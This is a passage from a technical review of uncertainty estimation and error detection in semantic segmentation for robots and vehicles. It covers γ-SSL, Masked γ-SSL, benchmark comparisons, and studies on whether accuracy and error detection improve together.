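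This addresses the weakness of softmax described in the background, that it compares classes only with each other. Suppose an image patch showing part of a horse has similarities of 0.5 to road, 0.2 to pavement and 0.1 to vegetation. γ-SSL divides similarities by 0.07 before applying softmax, which on its own would give road a probability of 98%. But it also includes $\gamma$ in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra class, "none of these". If $\gamma$ is 0.7, this extra class gets 94% and road gets 5%.

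### Choosing γ without labels

To estimate which pixels it gets wrong, the network segments two altered versions of each unlabelled image. The training program crops the image at random, then uses the whole crop for one version and enlarges part of it for the other. It also changes the colours of both. After the network segments them, the program aligns the two results so that it can compare the same pixels.

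Williams and colleagues assume that a pixel is probably classified correctly if it gets the same class in both versions, and probably misclassified otherwise. A consistency mask records 1 for each pixel that keeps its class and 0 for the rest. The program then sets $\gamma$ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. It counts the inconsistent pixels, sorts all pixels by their highest similarity, and marks that many as uncertain, starting from the lowest.

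The table shows an invented example with eight pixels.

| Pixel shows | Class in version 1 | Class in version 2 | Consistent | Highest similarity | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | road | road | yes | 0.93 | certain |
| Hedge | vegetation | vegetation | yes | 0.90 | certain |
| Asphalt | road | road | yes | 0.86 | certain |
| Horse's flank | road | road | yes | 0.81 | certain |
| Kerb | pavement | road | no | 0.74 | certain |
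| Gravel road | road | road | yes | 0.66 | uncertain |
| Horse's mane | vegetation | road | no | 0.52 | uncertain |
| Telephone box | pavement | vegetation | no | 0.41 | uncertain |

Three pixels are inconsistent, so the three with the lowest similarity become uncertain and $\gamma$ is 0.74. The two groups differ because the kerb is inconsistent but certain, and the gravel is consistent but uncertain. Training is meant to reduce such mismatches.

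### A loss for the certain pixels only

The training program next adjusts the network to make the two versions agree, but only on pixels marked certain:

$$L_c = \frac{\sum_i M_i \, \mathcal{H}(p'_i, p_i)}{\sum_i M_i}$$

$M_i$ is 1 for a certain pixel and 0 for an uncertain one, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities in the two versions. Lowering this loss moves the features of certain pixels towards their nearest prototypes. The loss does not pull the features of uncertain pixels towards prototypes, so the gap between the two groups widens. In the example, it pushes the kerb towards one consistent class but does not push the gravel towards any class. The program then recalculates $\gamma$ on the next batch of images and repeats the process.

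The idea resembles an older method for networks that predict a quantity, such as distance. There, the network outputs both an estimate $f$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss is

$$L = \frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

If the estimate is wrong by 4 metres, the loss is 8 with $\sigma = 1$ but only 1.9 with $\sigma = 4$. The network can therefore lower the loss by improving the estimate or by giving a large uncertainty, but the logarithm penalises it for doing the latter everywhere. This method needs the true answer $y$. γ-SSL uses consistency instead of labels, and its rule for choosing $\gamma$ serves the same purpose as the logarithm because it limits the number of uncertain pixels to the number of inconsistent ones.

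When Williams and colleagues applied the loss to every pixel instead of leaving out the uncertain ones, the AUROC in London fell from 0.895 to 0.805. Using a separate threshold for each class also made detection worse, although one might expect varied classes to need looser thresholds.

### Preventing collapse

A network can make its two segmentations agree perfectly by giving nearly every pixel the same class, whatever the image shows. When training used $L_c$ alone, the features tended to collapse onto a few prototypes in this way. Consistency then does not indicate accuracy, and no threshold can separate correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones.

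Three further losses counteract this. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled Cityscapes images, which maintains the network's ability to recognise the classes there. Another spreads out the features of the unlabelled images by penalising similar pairs:

$$L_u \propto \sum_{i\neq j} e^{-2\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}$$

Two identical vectors add 1 to this sum and two opposite ones add 0.0003, so the penalty would be close to its maximum if all the features gathered around one prototype. A final loss lowers each prototype's similarity to its nearest neighbour, which keeps the classes apart.

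The network also passes one version of the image through an ordinary segmentation layer and compares the other with the prototypes. $L_c$ adjusts neither the segmentation layer nor the prototypes, so it cannot simply tune the two branches to give the same meaningless answer. Beforehand, the network trains on labelled images so that its first consistency masks already contain some information about accuracy.

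Using two different kinds of branch did more to prevent collapse than the two spreading losses did. Without the losses, the AUROC in London fell to 0.815, but the network did not collapse completely. With two branches of the same kind, it nearly always collapsed and labelled almost everything as road, as described earlier.

### Results on the 2024 benchmark

Williams and colleagues tested the method on more than 700 images of London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands, which they had labelled themselves. The images are part of the SAX project, an Oxford collection of driving data. Every method trained on labelled images from Cityscapes and used a network of about the same small size. γ-SSL also trained on unlabelled images from each test region. A curriculum variant trained on unlabelled images from London first and then on ones from the New Forest or the Highlands, which made the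 change at each stage smaller.

The table shows the AUROC for each region and the number of images processed per second on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 159 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 159 |
| Ensemble of ten, predictive entropy | 0.603 | 0.629 | 0.608 | 16.6 |
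| Dropout, eight runs, predictive entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 | 19.6 |
| Dropout, eight runs, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 | 19.6 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 183 |
| γ-SSL with curriculum | – | 0.880 | 0.859 | 183 |

γ-SSL had the highest AUROC in every region, and it ran about nine times as fast as dropout. A camera that records 30 images per second would outpace both dropout and the ensemble, even on this hardware. The ensemble's speed of 16.6 also requires enough memory to hold all ten networks at once. Loading them one at a time reduced it to 3.0.

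The improvement comes partly from the score and partly from the training. Williams and colleagues took the network from the softmax row, which was trained only on Cityscapes, and scored its pixels by similarity to prototypes instead. In London, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.803, above the best dropout result, and training on unlabelled London images produced the rest of the gain. In the Highlands, changing the score gave an AUROC of 0.720, and most of the later gain depended on the curriculum.

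The ensembles did surprisingly badly for a method that Gillis and Trappenberg describe as the gold standard. One reason seems to be the limited variety of images in Cityscapes. When the researchers used Berkeley DeepDrive as the labelled data instead, the ten-network ensemble's AUROC in the Highlands rose from 0.608 to 0.866, slightly above the 0.855 of γ-SSL with curriculum. γ-SSL remained ahead in London and the New Forest, though by less than before. More varied labelled data can therefore provide much of the benefit of γ-SSL's unlabelled images, if the robot has enough computing power to run ten networks.

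### What γ-SSL misses

γ-SSL needs images from the region where the robot will work. When Williams and colleagues ran the same training on Cityscapes images instead of local ones, the AUROC dropped to 0.793 in London and 0.669 in the Highlands, where even the softmax probability did slightly better. Collecting unlabelled images is cheap if a robot can drive around the new region, but it isn't possible for conditions that nobody has foreseen.

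The training carries over to some extent to a new dataset. The model trained on Highland images had an AUROC of 0.852 on WildDash, although none of its training images, labelled or unlabelled, came from that dataset. The best alternative, an ensemble of five, had an AUROC of 0.803. The Highland model still did worse on WildDash than in the regions it had trained for.

A more basic limit is that the method uses consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, so it cannot detect an error that persists through cropping and recolouring. In the eight-pixel example, the network labels the horse's flank as road in both versions of the image, so the training treats the label as probably right. Because the pixel is also classed as certain, the loss moves its features closer to the road prototype, which makes the error harder to detect.

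The number of pixels the rule marks as certain equals the number that are consistent, so it must mark some errors as certain whenever more pixels are consistent than correct. If 80% of pixels are consistent but only 70% are correct, for example, at least 10% of all pixels must be both wrong and certain, however well the similarities rank them. Stronger changes to the image would expose more of the consistent errors, but they would also make the network inconsistent on pixels it normally classifies correctly.

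Many errors on unknown objects are inconsistent, though. In examples from Williams and colleagues, the network labelled a telephone box in the New Forest and a pile of timber in the Highlands as vehicles, but γ-SSL marked both as uncertain.

### Masked γ-SSL

*Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cropping with a harder test. It hides about half of an image's small square patches at random, and the network has to segment the whole image from the rest. In a familiar scene, the visible patches contain enough information to fill in the gaps, but in an unfamiliar one, the result is likely to differ from the segmentation of the full image.

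The method begins with DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on a broad collection of unlabelled images. The researchers use it to initialise a segmentation network, train that network on Cityscapes and freeze its parameters. They then train a second network, also starting from DINOv2, on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled target images. For each unlabelled image, the frozen network segments the full image and the second network segments a masked copy. As before, the loss applies only to pixels marked certain, and the threshold is set so that the share of pixels marked certain equals the share that are consistent.

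Because one of the two networks never changes, they cannot both change in ways that make them agree trivially, so the method does not use the spreading losses or the prototypes. Its confidence score is again the largest softmax probability, but the network's training has made it more informative.

Masking was also less sensitive to its settings than the older cropping method. In the New Forest, its best $F_{0.5}$ scores were 0.945 with 25% of the patches hidden and 0.951 with 75% hidden. Two versions of the cropping method, also built on DINOv2, scored 0.926 and 0.891.

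The next table gives the best $F_{0.5}$ for networks that all start from DINOv2. For each column, the masked method's network was trained on unlabelled images from that column's region.

| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.805 |
| Dropout, ten runs | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.805 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.891 |
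| Masked γ-SSL | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.905 |

With a stronger starting model, the ensembles come within about 0.01 of Masked γ-SSL, and ten networks are hardly better than five. The main advantage of Masked γ-SSL over an ensemble is therefore that it needs only one run per image. It is as fast as using the softmax probability of an ordinary network and clearly better, especially in the Highlands.

### Comparisons from 2026

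In November 2026, Hofman, Damke and colleagues published *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, together with a comparison of 23 methods. On ImageNet, they rejected the images to which each method assigned the highest uncertainty and measured the accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. They also measured how well each method detected images from outside ImageNet's classes, called out-of-distribution (OoD) images. Near OoD images resemble ImageNet's own more closely than far OoD images do.

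| Method | Accuracy after rejection | AUROC, near OoD | AUROC, far OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Evidential learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

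DDU, a deterministic uncertainty method, measures how common a set of features was in training. The credal wrapper converts an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible probability distributions.

The ordinary network was hard to beat at rejecting errors. The ensemble lowered the average error among accepted images from 7.3% to 6.5%, but some of this improvement may come from better classification, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than one network. Dropout, the sub-ensemble and evidential learning all did worse than the ordinary network. Methods differed more in recognising unfamiliar images, where the ensemble and the credal wrapper had a clear advantage on far OoD images.

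These results partly conflict with the July 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, who rate feature-density methods as comparable to deep ensembles for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where DDU scored 0.899 on near OoD images and the ensemble scored 0.901. On ImageNet, however, DDU scored well below an ordinary network. Gillis and Trappenberg relied partly on tests with small images, and they warn that rankings depend on the dataset.

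The accuracy test used ordinary ImageNet images, so it does not measure how well these methods find errors after a distributional shift. It also concerns whole images, not individual pixels. For segmentation, *U-SEG* (2026) examined many combinations of datasets, networks and uncertainty methods. It found that dropout, test-time augmentation and combining predictions over time can be useful under many conditions, but a designer has to check that the right conditions hold.

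In October 2026, *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues) measured the effect of bad weather. The researchers divided each segmentation into connected regions of one class and trained a simple statistical model to predict which regions were failures. A region counted as a failure if it did not overlap any labelled region of its class. The model used the predicted class and 18 measurements, such as the region's size, shape and class probabilities. They fitted it on 300 Cityscapes images and tested it on 200 others and on 400 images from ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and darkness. The last two columns give the share of failures among the regions that remained after the researchers rejected the most doubtful 10%.

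| Segmentation network | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, ACDC | Failures left, Cityscapes | Failures left, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.740 | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| DeepLab | 0.838 | 0.744 | 24.5% | 56.5% |
| OCRNet | 0.839 | 0.788 | 26.7% | 48.2% |

The failure rates are high because a region of a few pixels counts as much as a whole road, so they cannot be compared with pixel error rates. They rise in bad weather mainly because the segmentation gets worse. For DeepLab on ACDC, even a perfect ranking would have left a failure rate of at least 45%, because only a tenth of the regions could be rejected. But the AUROC, which does not depend on the rejection limit, fell for all three networks, so detection itself became less reliable in the conditions where the networks failed more often.

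Kang and colleagues also tried MetaSeg, an established alternative that uses a different set of measurements. On Cityscapes, with DeepLab, MetaSeg's AUROC (0.842) was slightly higher than the simple model's, but it left slightly more failures (24.7%). Across three networks and four sets of images, it had no clear advantage in removing failures. Training more flexible models on the simple model's measurements was more promising. These models predicted failures better for all three networks on Cityscapes, but the researchers did not test whether the improvement holds in bad weather.

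## Whether accuracy and error detection improve independently

A network can classify nearly everything correctly and still give no useful warning of its errors. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor can avoid every wrong prediction from Model B by ignoring those with confidence below 0.5. With Model A, the investor must accept a 5% risk of error on every trade or not trade at all.

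Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores. Model B has a perfect AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.4. Averaged over all levels of coverage, Model B makes far more unnoticed errors, with an AUGRC of 0.18 against 0.025 for Model A. Only 40% of Model B's predictions are correct, so anyone who uses more than that has to use some wrong ones. A robot that could act on only 40% of its outputs might be too slow to be worth building.

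The example shows that accuracy and error detection can differ completely. It does not show that they are "orthogonal" in Williams's stronger sense, which depends on what happens when engineers improve a real network.

### The study of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured accuracy and error detection in 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers published by other researchers. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. The AUROC for error detection ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy, which compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.03, so a classifier's rank in accuracy was almost unrelated to its rank in error detection.

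EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer, but had the worst AUROC of all 523 models. No confidence threshold made its accepted answers more than 95% accurate, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever fewer than half of its answers were accepted. Another vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about.

Within a single family of networks, however, accuracy and AUROC were often strongly correlated. The table gives the Spearman correlation of AUROC with accuracy and with the number of parameters.

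| Family | Models | With accuracy | With parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | 0.16 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | −0.79 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.63 |
| CLIP, without further training | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The correlation for the whole collection is therefore near zero even though some families show strong correlations in opposite directions. A team that replaces its ViT with a more accurate one can expect better error detection too, while a team that replaces its EfficientNetV2 with a more accurate one should expect worse detection. Some of these families are small, and the ViT row covers only models trained by recipes that gave unusually good confidence scores. For 26 vision transformers trained in other ways, the correlation between accuracy and error detection was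 0.23.

The XCiT rows differ only in distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's output probabilities as well as the labels. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise identical models and found that distillation almost always raised the AUROC. It helped even when the teacher network's confidence scores were worse than the student's final scores. In one set of experiments, the student was a version of the teacher with some parts removed. The smaller student detected its errors better than the teacher did, and nobody had a good explanation for this.

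Pretraining on a larger set of labelled images helped much less. It raised the AUROC by an average of 0.0016 in eight pairs of vision transformers, but tended to lower the AUROC in a wider comparison.

### How much depends on the score

A network can have a poor AUROC because of how engineers calculate confidence, even if its outputs contain enough information to find the errors. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which doesn't change any of a model's answers, raised the AUROC of most models. The weakest models gained the most and closed much of the gap with the mediocre ones.

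Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, yet it can change which of two images has the higher confidence, though only when there are three or more classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with two inputs. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare and that temperature scaling can do little for detection. Their tests on 100 classes support this, but the gains that Galil and colleagues measured on ImageNet's 1,000 classes suggest that the effect can be larger when there are many classes.

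Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, went further with 84 ImageNet classifiers. They divided the logits of each image by their $p$-norm and used the largest result as the confidence score:

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

With $p = 2$, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a score of 0.873. Doubling all three leaves this score unchanged but raises the largest softmax probability from 0.844 to 0.980. The new score therefore depends only on the relative sizes of the logits.

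The change completely fixed the confidence scores that had been much worse than the classifiers' accuracy would suggest. Afterwards, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each classifier performed when it could reject inputs. This is the best evidence against treating error detection as a quality of a network separate from its accuracy, since much of the variation among published classifiers seems to come from a fault that one line of code can correct.

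Cattelan and Silva's result does not show whether higher accuracy improves detection. Selective risk depends on both the error rate and how well the score ranks predictions. If the new score gave all 84 classifiers the same AUROC, accuracy would account for every remaining difference in selective risk without affecting detection. The result also concerns ImageNet classifiers, and a repaired score may not separate errors as well after a distribution shift.

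### Which errors a better network removes

The ten pixels used earlier to explain thresholds show how detection can get worse when training removes only the easily recognised errors. Ranked from most to least confident, the fifth, eighth and ninth pixels were wrong, and the system marked the first seven certain. The table shows what happens if training changes some answers but none of the confidence scores.

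| Change | Error rate | AUROC | Detection rate | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.762 | 67% | 10% |
| Eighth and ninth pixels corrected | 10% | 0.444 | 0% | 10% |
| Fifth pixel corrected | 20% | 0.875 | 100% | 0% |
| Tenth pixel made wrong | 40% | 0.917 | 75% | 10% |

Correcting the eighth and ninth pixels cuts the error rate by two thirds, but the system was already rejecting both, so the robot acts on the same seven pixels, one of which is still wrong. Correcting the fifth pixel reduces the error rate by less but removes the only unnoticed error. In the last row the network gets worse, yet its AUROC and detection rate both rise because the new error has the lowest confidence. Neither this change nor correcting the eighth and ninth pixels alters the rate of unnoticed errors, $e(1-d)$.

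Critics have used cases like the last row to argue that AUROC rewards inaccurate models. Galil and colleagues reply that in real networks the confidence scores change along with the answers, and that the model with the highest AUROC in their study had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that a high AUROC does not usually come from low accuracy, but it does not show which errors disappear when engineers improve a particular network. The negative correlations for XCiT and EfficientNetV2 could arise because their larger versions mostly corrected low-confidence errors, but the study did not test this.

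### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a network with an ideal version of itself that gives the same answers but ranks every right one above every wrong one. If the network has accuracy $a$, the ideal version's accuracy on accepted outputs at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give the accepted outputs minus their actual accuracy. In London, for example, γ-SSL classified 70.3% of pixels correctly and marked 71.7% as certain. With a perfect ranking, 98% of the certain pixels would have been correct, but only 87% were, so the gap was about 11 percentage points. For softmax confidence on the Cityscapes-only network, the gap was about 20 points at a somewhat lower coverage.

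Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: noise in the labels or images, limited model capacity, poor ranking, sampling error in the test, and a remainder made up of imperfect training and distributional shift. They prove an upper bound of the form

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capacity}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ranking}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sampling}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

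This is not always true with their printed formula for the capacity term. If each of a network's answers has a 10% chance of being right, the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9, but the noise, capacity and ranking terms can add up to only 0.1.

A small change repairs the formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the network's answer to an input is right, and $q_{\max}$ the probability for the best possible answer. Let $A$ be the inputs that the system accepts, and $A^*$ an equally large selection of the inputs with the highest $q$. When coverage is no higher than accuracy, the gap apart from sampling error is exactly

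$$\Delta(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1-q_{\max} \mid A^*]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_{\max}-q \mid A^*]}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A]}_{\text{ranking}}$$

At higher coverage, the sum is an upper bound. Here the capacity and ranking terms include the effects of imperfect training and shift, because these change $q$ and the order of the scores. The sampling term is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ independent test outputs, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Testing four times as many outputs halves this term.

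Suppose a network classifies 100 pixels of three kinds.

| Pixels | Number | Chance that the network is right | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Distant objects | 30 | 80% | 90% |
| Gravel road | 20 | 30% | 100% |

The expected accuracy is 80%. At 60% coverage, the ideal selection is all the asphalt and ten of the distant objects, which would contain two errors on average. But this network is overconfident about gravel, so it accepts the asphalt and ten gravel pixels, which contain seven errors on average. Noise accounts for one of the seven, capacity for one and ranking for five. The gap is 7/60, or 11.7%.

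An engineer could repair the ranking so that the system accepts distant objects before gravel. This would reduce the expected errors from seven to two and leave accuracy at 80%. Alternatively, the engineer could train the network to classify gravel correctly every time. Accuracy would rise to 94%, and the accepted pixels would contain no errors, even if no confidence score changed. The network's high confidence about gravel would then be justified, so better classification would also have fixed the ranking error.

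Training on distant objects would be much less useful. If the network's accuracy on them reached 90%, the highest possible, overall accuracy would rise to 83%, but the system would still accept ten gravel pixels and make seven errors. The capacity term would fall from one error to zero, and the ranking term would rise from five to six. Whether higher accuracy helps detection therefore depends on where the improvement occurs.

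Rabanser and Papernot also say that when confidence is the largest softmax probability, training that brings the network's probabilities closer to the true ones tends to improve both accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence. Training a separate part of the network to predict whether each answer is right can improve the ranking without affecting accuracy.

### Experiments on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources of the gap separately. To vary noise, they generated two crescent-shaped clouds of points and increased their overlap. The gap grew with the overlap, and it was also larger for images on which human labellers disagreed most. To vary capacity, they trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on photographs in 100 classes and on photographs of cars. The larger networks came closer to their ideal curves.

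They then kept the type of network fixed and compared ways of scoring confidence. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. A method that adjusts the labels of uncertain images during training reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. The gap widened under distributional shift, both with artificially corrupted images, where it grew with the severity of the corruption, and with medical images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

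Another test was to train a small second network to predict the first network's errors from the first network's internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the first one's confidence score does, the features contain information that the score doesn't use. On an easy ten-class dataset, the second network gained little advantage as training went on. On the 100-class dataset and the cars, it gained a clear advantage over softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but not over the ensemble. An engineer could use this test to decide whether to work on the score or on the network.

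Part of the larger networks' advantage over smaller ones comes from the measure itself, because the area under the gap curve shrinks as accuracy rises even if detection does not improve. With random confidence scores, a network with accuracy $a$ has an area of $a\ln(1/a)$. Galil and colleagues give the example of two models that cannot rank their outputs. The one with 20% accuracy has an area of 0.32, and the one with 80% accuracy has an area of 0.18.

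### Training changes that affect one or both

Some methods affect how well a network detects its errors but barely change its accuracy. Galil and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 runs per image, to eleven networks. For VGG16, accuracy went from 73.36% to 73.33%, while the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.850. The AUROC fell for the other ten networks too. This comparison used images from ImageNet's classes, and the same researchers found that dropout did well at detecting images from other classes.

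Fine-tuning can improve error detection in the source domain and damage it elsewhere. In *Masked γ-SSL*, Williams and colleagues compared networks whose pretrained encoder was either frozen or fine-tuned on labelled Cityscapes images. The encoder was DINOv2 or its less capable predecessor, DINOv1. The table gives the best $F_{0.5}$ for softmax confidence and, in brackets, the share of pixels that were both right and certain at the threshold that achieves it. BDD stands for Berkeley DeepDrive.

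| Encoder | Cityscapes | London | New Forest | Highlands | BDD | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, frozen | 0.912 (67.0%) | 0.859 (57.9%) | 0.899 (61.2%) | 0.820 (35.9%) | 0.886 (58.6%) | 0.860 (48.3%) |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.933 (71.4%) | 0.899 (65.8%) | 0.916 (64.1%) | 0.857 (50.7%) | 0.925 (67.8%) | 0.908 (60.9%) |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.944 (73.9%) | 0.881 (67.4%) | 0.883 (65.9%) | 0.805 (45.8%) | 0.894 (67.4%) | 0.870 (60.3%) |

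Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised $F_{0.5}$ on Cityscapes but lowered it on all five other datasets, most in the Highlands. Testing only on Cityscapes would have missed this decline. In London and the New Forest, the fine-tuned network was both correct and certain on slightly more pixels than the frozen one, but it also made more mistakes. $F_{0.5}$ penalises unnoticed errors at full weight and false alarms at a quarter of that weight. In London, this weighted sum rose from 9.2% of pixels to 11.4%.

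Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the features too specialised to separate unknown objects, such as the horse, from the known classes. Fine-tuning did less damage to DINOv1 and even raised its $F_{0.5}$ on Berkeley DeepDrive from 0.886 to 0.896, perhaps because its original features were less general.

Better pretraining, by contrast, improved both figures on all six datasets when a frozen DINOv2 replaced a frozen DINOv1. Because $F_{0.5}$ depends on accuracy as well as ranking, the table cannot show how much of this gain came from detection alone. Still, this single change made the networks more useful and their certain outputs more trustworthy, in both familiar and unfamiliar places.

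The earlier γ-SSL experiments come closer to separating the two routes, because Williams and colleagues also trained a version with the consistency loss on every pixel, which resembles ordinary semi-supervised learning. The next table compares this version with γ-SSL and with a network trained without unlabelled images. All three use similarity to prototypes as the confidence score. The figures are the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of pixels that are both correct and certain at the threshold with the best misclassification-detection accuracy.

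| Training on unlabelled images | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.803 (48.2%) | 0.774 (42.4%) | 0.720 (20.4%) |
| Loss on all pixels | 0.805 (58.6%) | 0.761 (42.6%) | 0.711 (17.4%) |
| Loss on certain pixels only | 0.895 (62.5%) | 0.880 (48.3%) | 0.776 (26.0%) |

In London, applying the loss to all pixels raised the share of pixels on which the network was both correct and certain by ten percentage points, but did not change the AUROC. This is close to what we would expect from a method that only reduces errors if accuracy and error detection are "orthogonal", although the share can also rise because the network marks fewer correct pixels as uncertain. In the other two regions, the same training had almost no benefit or made the results slightly worse.

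Leaving the uncertain pixels out of the loss improved both figures everywhere, probably because a loss on all pixels also reinforces wrong answers. A method designed for detection therefore made the network more useful too, which would be unexpected if accuracy and error detection improved independently.

The effect of changing the labelled data varied by region. When Williams and colleagues trained γ-SSL with labels from Berkeley DeepDrive instead of Cityscapes, its accuracy in the New Forest rose from 59.5% to 66.6%, while its AUROC stayed almost the same, at 0.876 compared with 0.880. In the Highlands, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.5% and AUROC from 0.776 to 0.833. In London, both fell slightly. For softmax confidence, the more varied Berkeley DeepDrive labels raised AUROC in all three regions by 0.10 to 0.14.

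### Larger and more accurate models

If accuracy and error detection improved together, engineers could improve both by building more accurate models. Some evidence supports this for detecting unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022) that a classifier's accuracy on known classes correlated strongly with its ability to reject images from new ones, across different architectures and training losses. But rejecting new classes is a different task from finding errors on known classes, and the methods that Hofman and colleagues compared ranked differently on the two tasks.

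The evidence is less encouraging for segmentation. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues compared older convolutional networks with newer transformers. The newer models were much more robust to distributional shift, but their uncertainty estimates were not better overall in tests of calibration, misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection. This result bears more directly on Williams's argument than the ImageNet studies do, because a robot depends on segmentation in unfamiliar conditions. It favours treating error reduction and error detection as separate goals.

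Model size alone does not reliably predict error detection either. Plex is a family of large vision transformers designed specifically for good uncertainty estimates, and its largest version was trained on four billion images. From the smallest version to the largest, the AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.867 to 0.874 to 0.877. But Galil and colleagues found 18 other vision transformers that did better than the largest Plex with far less training data, including two small models with 22 and 36 million parameters. Scale helped a little within the Plex family, but the choice of training recipe mattered more.

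Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from 2025, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. They used the probability of the answer's first token as the confidence score. The larger model had a smaller area under the gap curve, and they conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. The last column below shows each area divided by the area that random scores would give at the same accuracy, so 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking no better than random.

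| Test | Model size | Accuracy | Area under gap curve | Relative to random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model has three times as many parameters and made between 29% and 37% fewer errors. On this relative measure, however, its confidence scores separated errors from right answers no better than the smaller model's did, and slightly worse on MMLU. These results fit Williams's claim better than the raw areas do, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two sizes of one model, both small by the standards of late 2026.

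## What the robot and its operators do with a warning

A warning prevents harm only if the robot has a safer action and enough time to carry it out. A delivery robot that recognises ice only once its wheels are on it will probably slip anyway. The fallback, the action the system takes when warned, can also cause harm. For example, another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a motorway lane.

### When acting on a warning is worthwhile

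Let $p$ be the share of warnings that are right, and $w$ the probability that the fallback prevents the harm when the warning is right. Let $k$ be the harm that the fallback itself causes, as a fraction of the harm from an error that nobody handles. Acting on warnings then reduces harm on average only if

$$p\,w > k$$

If 60% of warnings are right and stopping prevents the harm in 80% of those cases, it prevents harm after 48% of warnings. Stopping is then worthwhile if it does less than about half as much harm as the error would. Stopping a robot on a quiet pavement easily meets this condition, but stopping a car in a fast lane may not.

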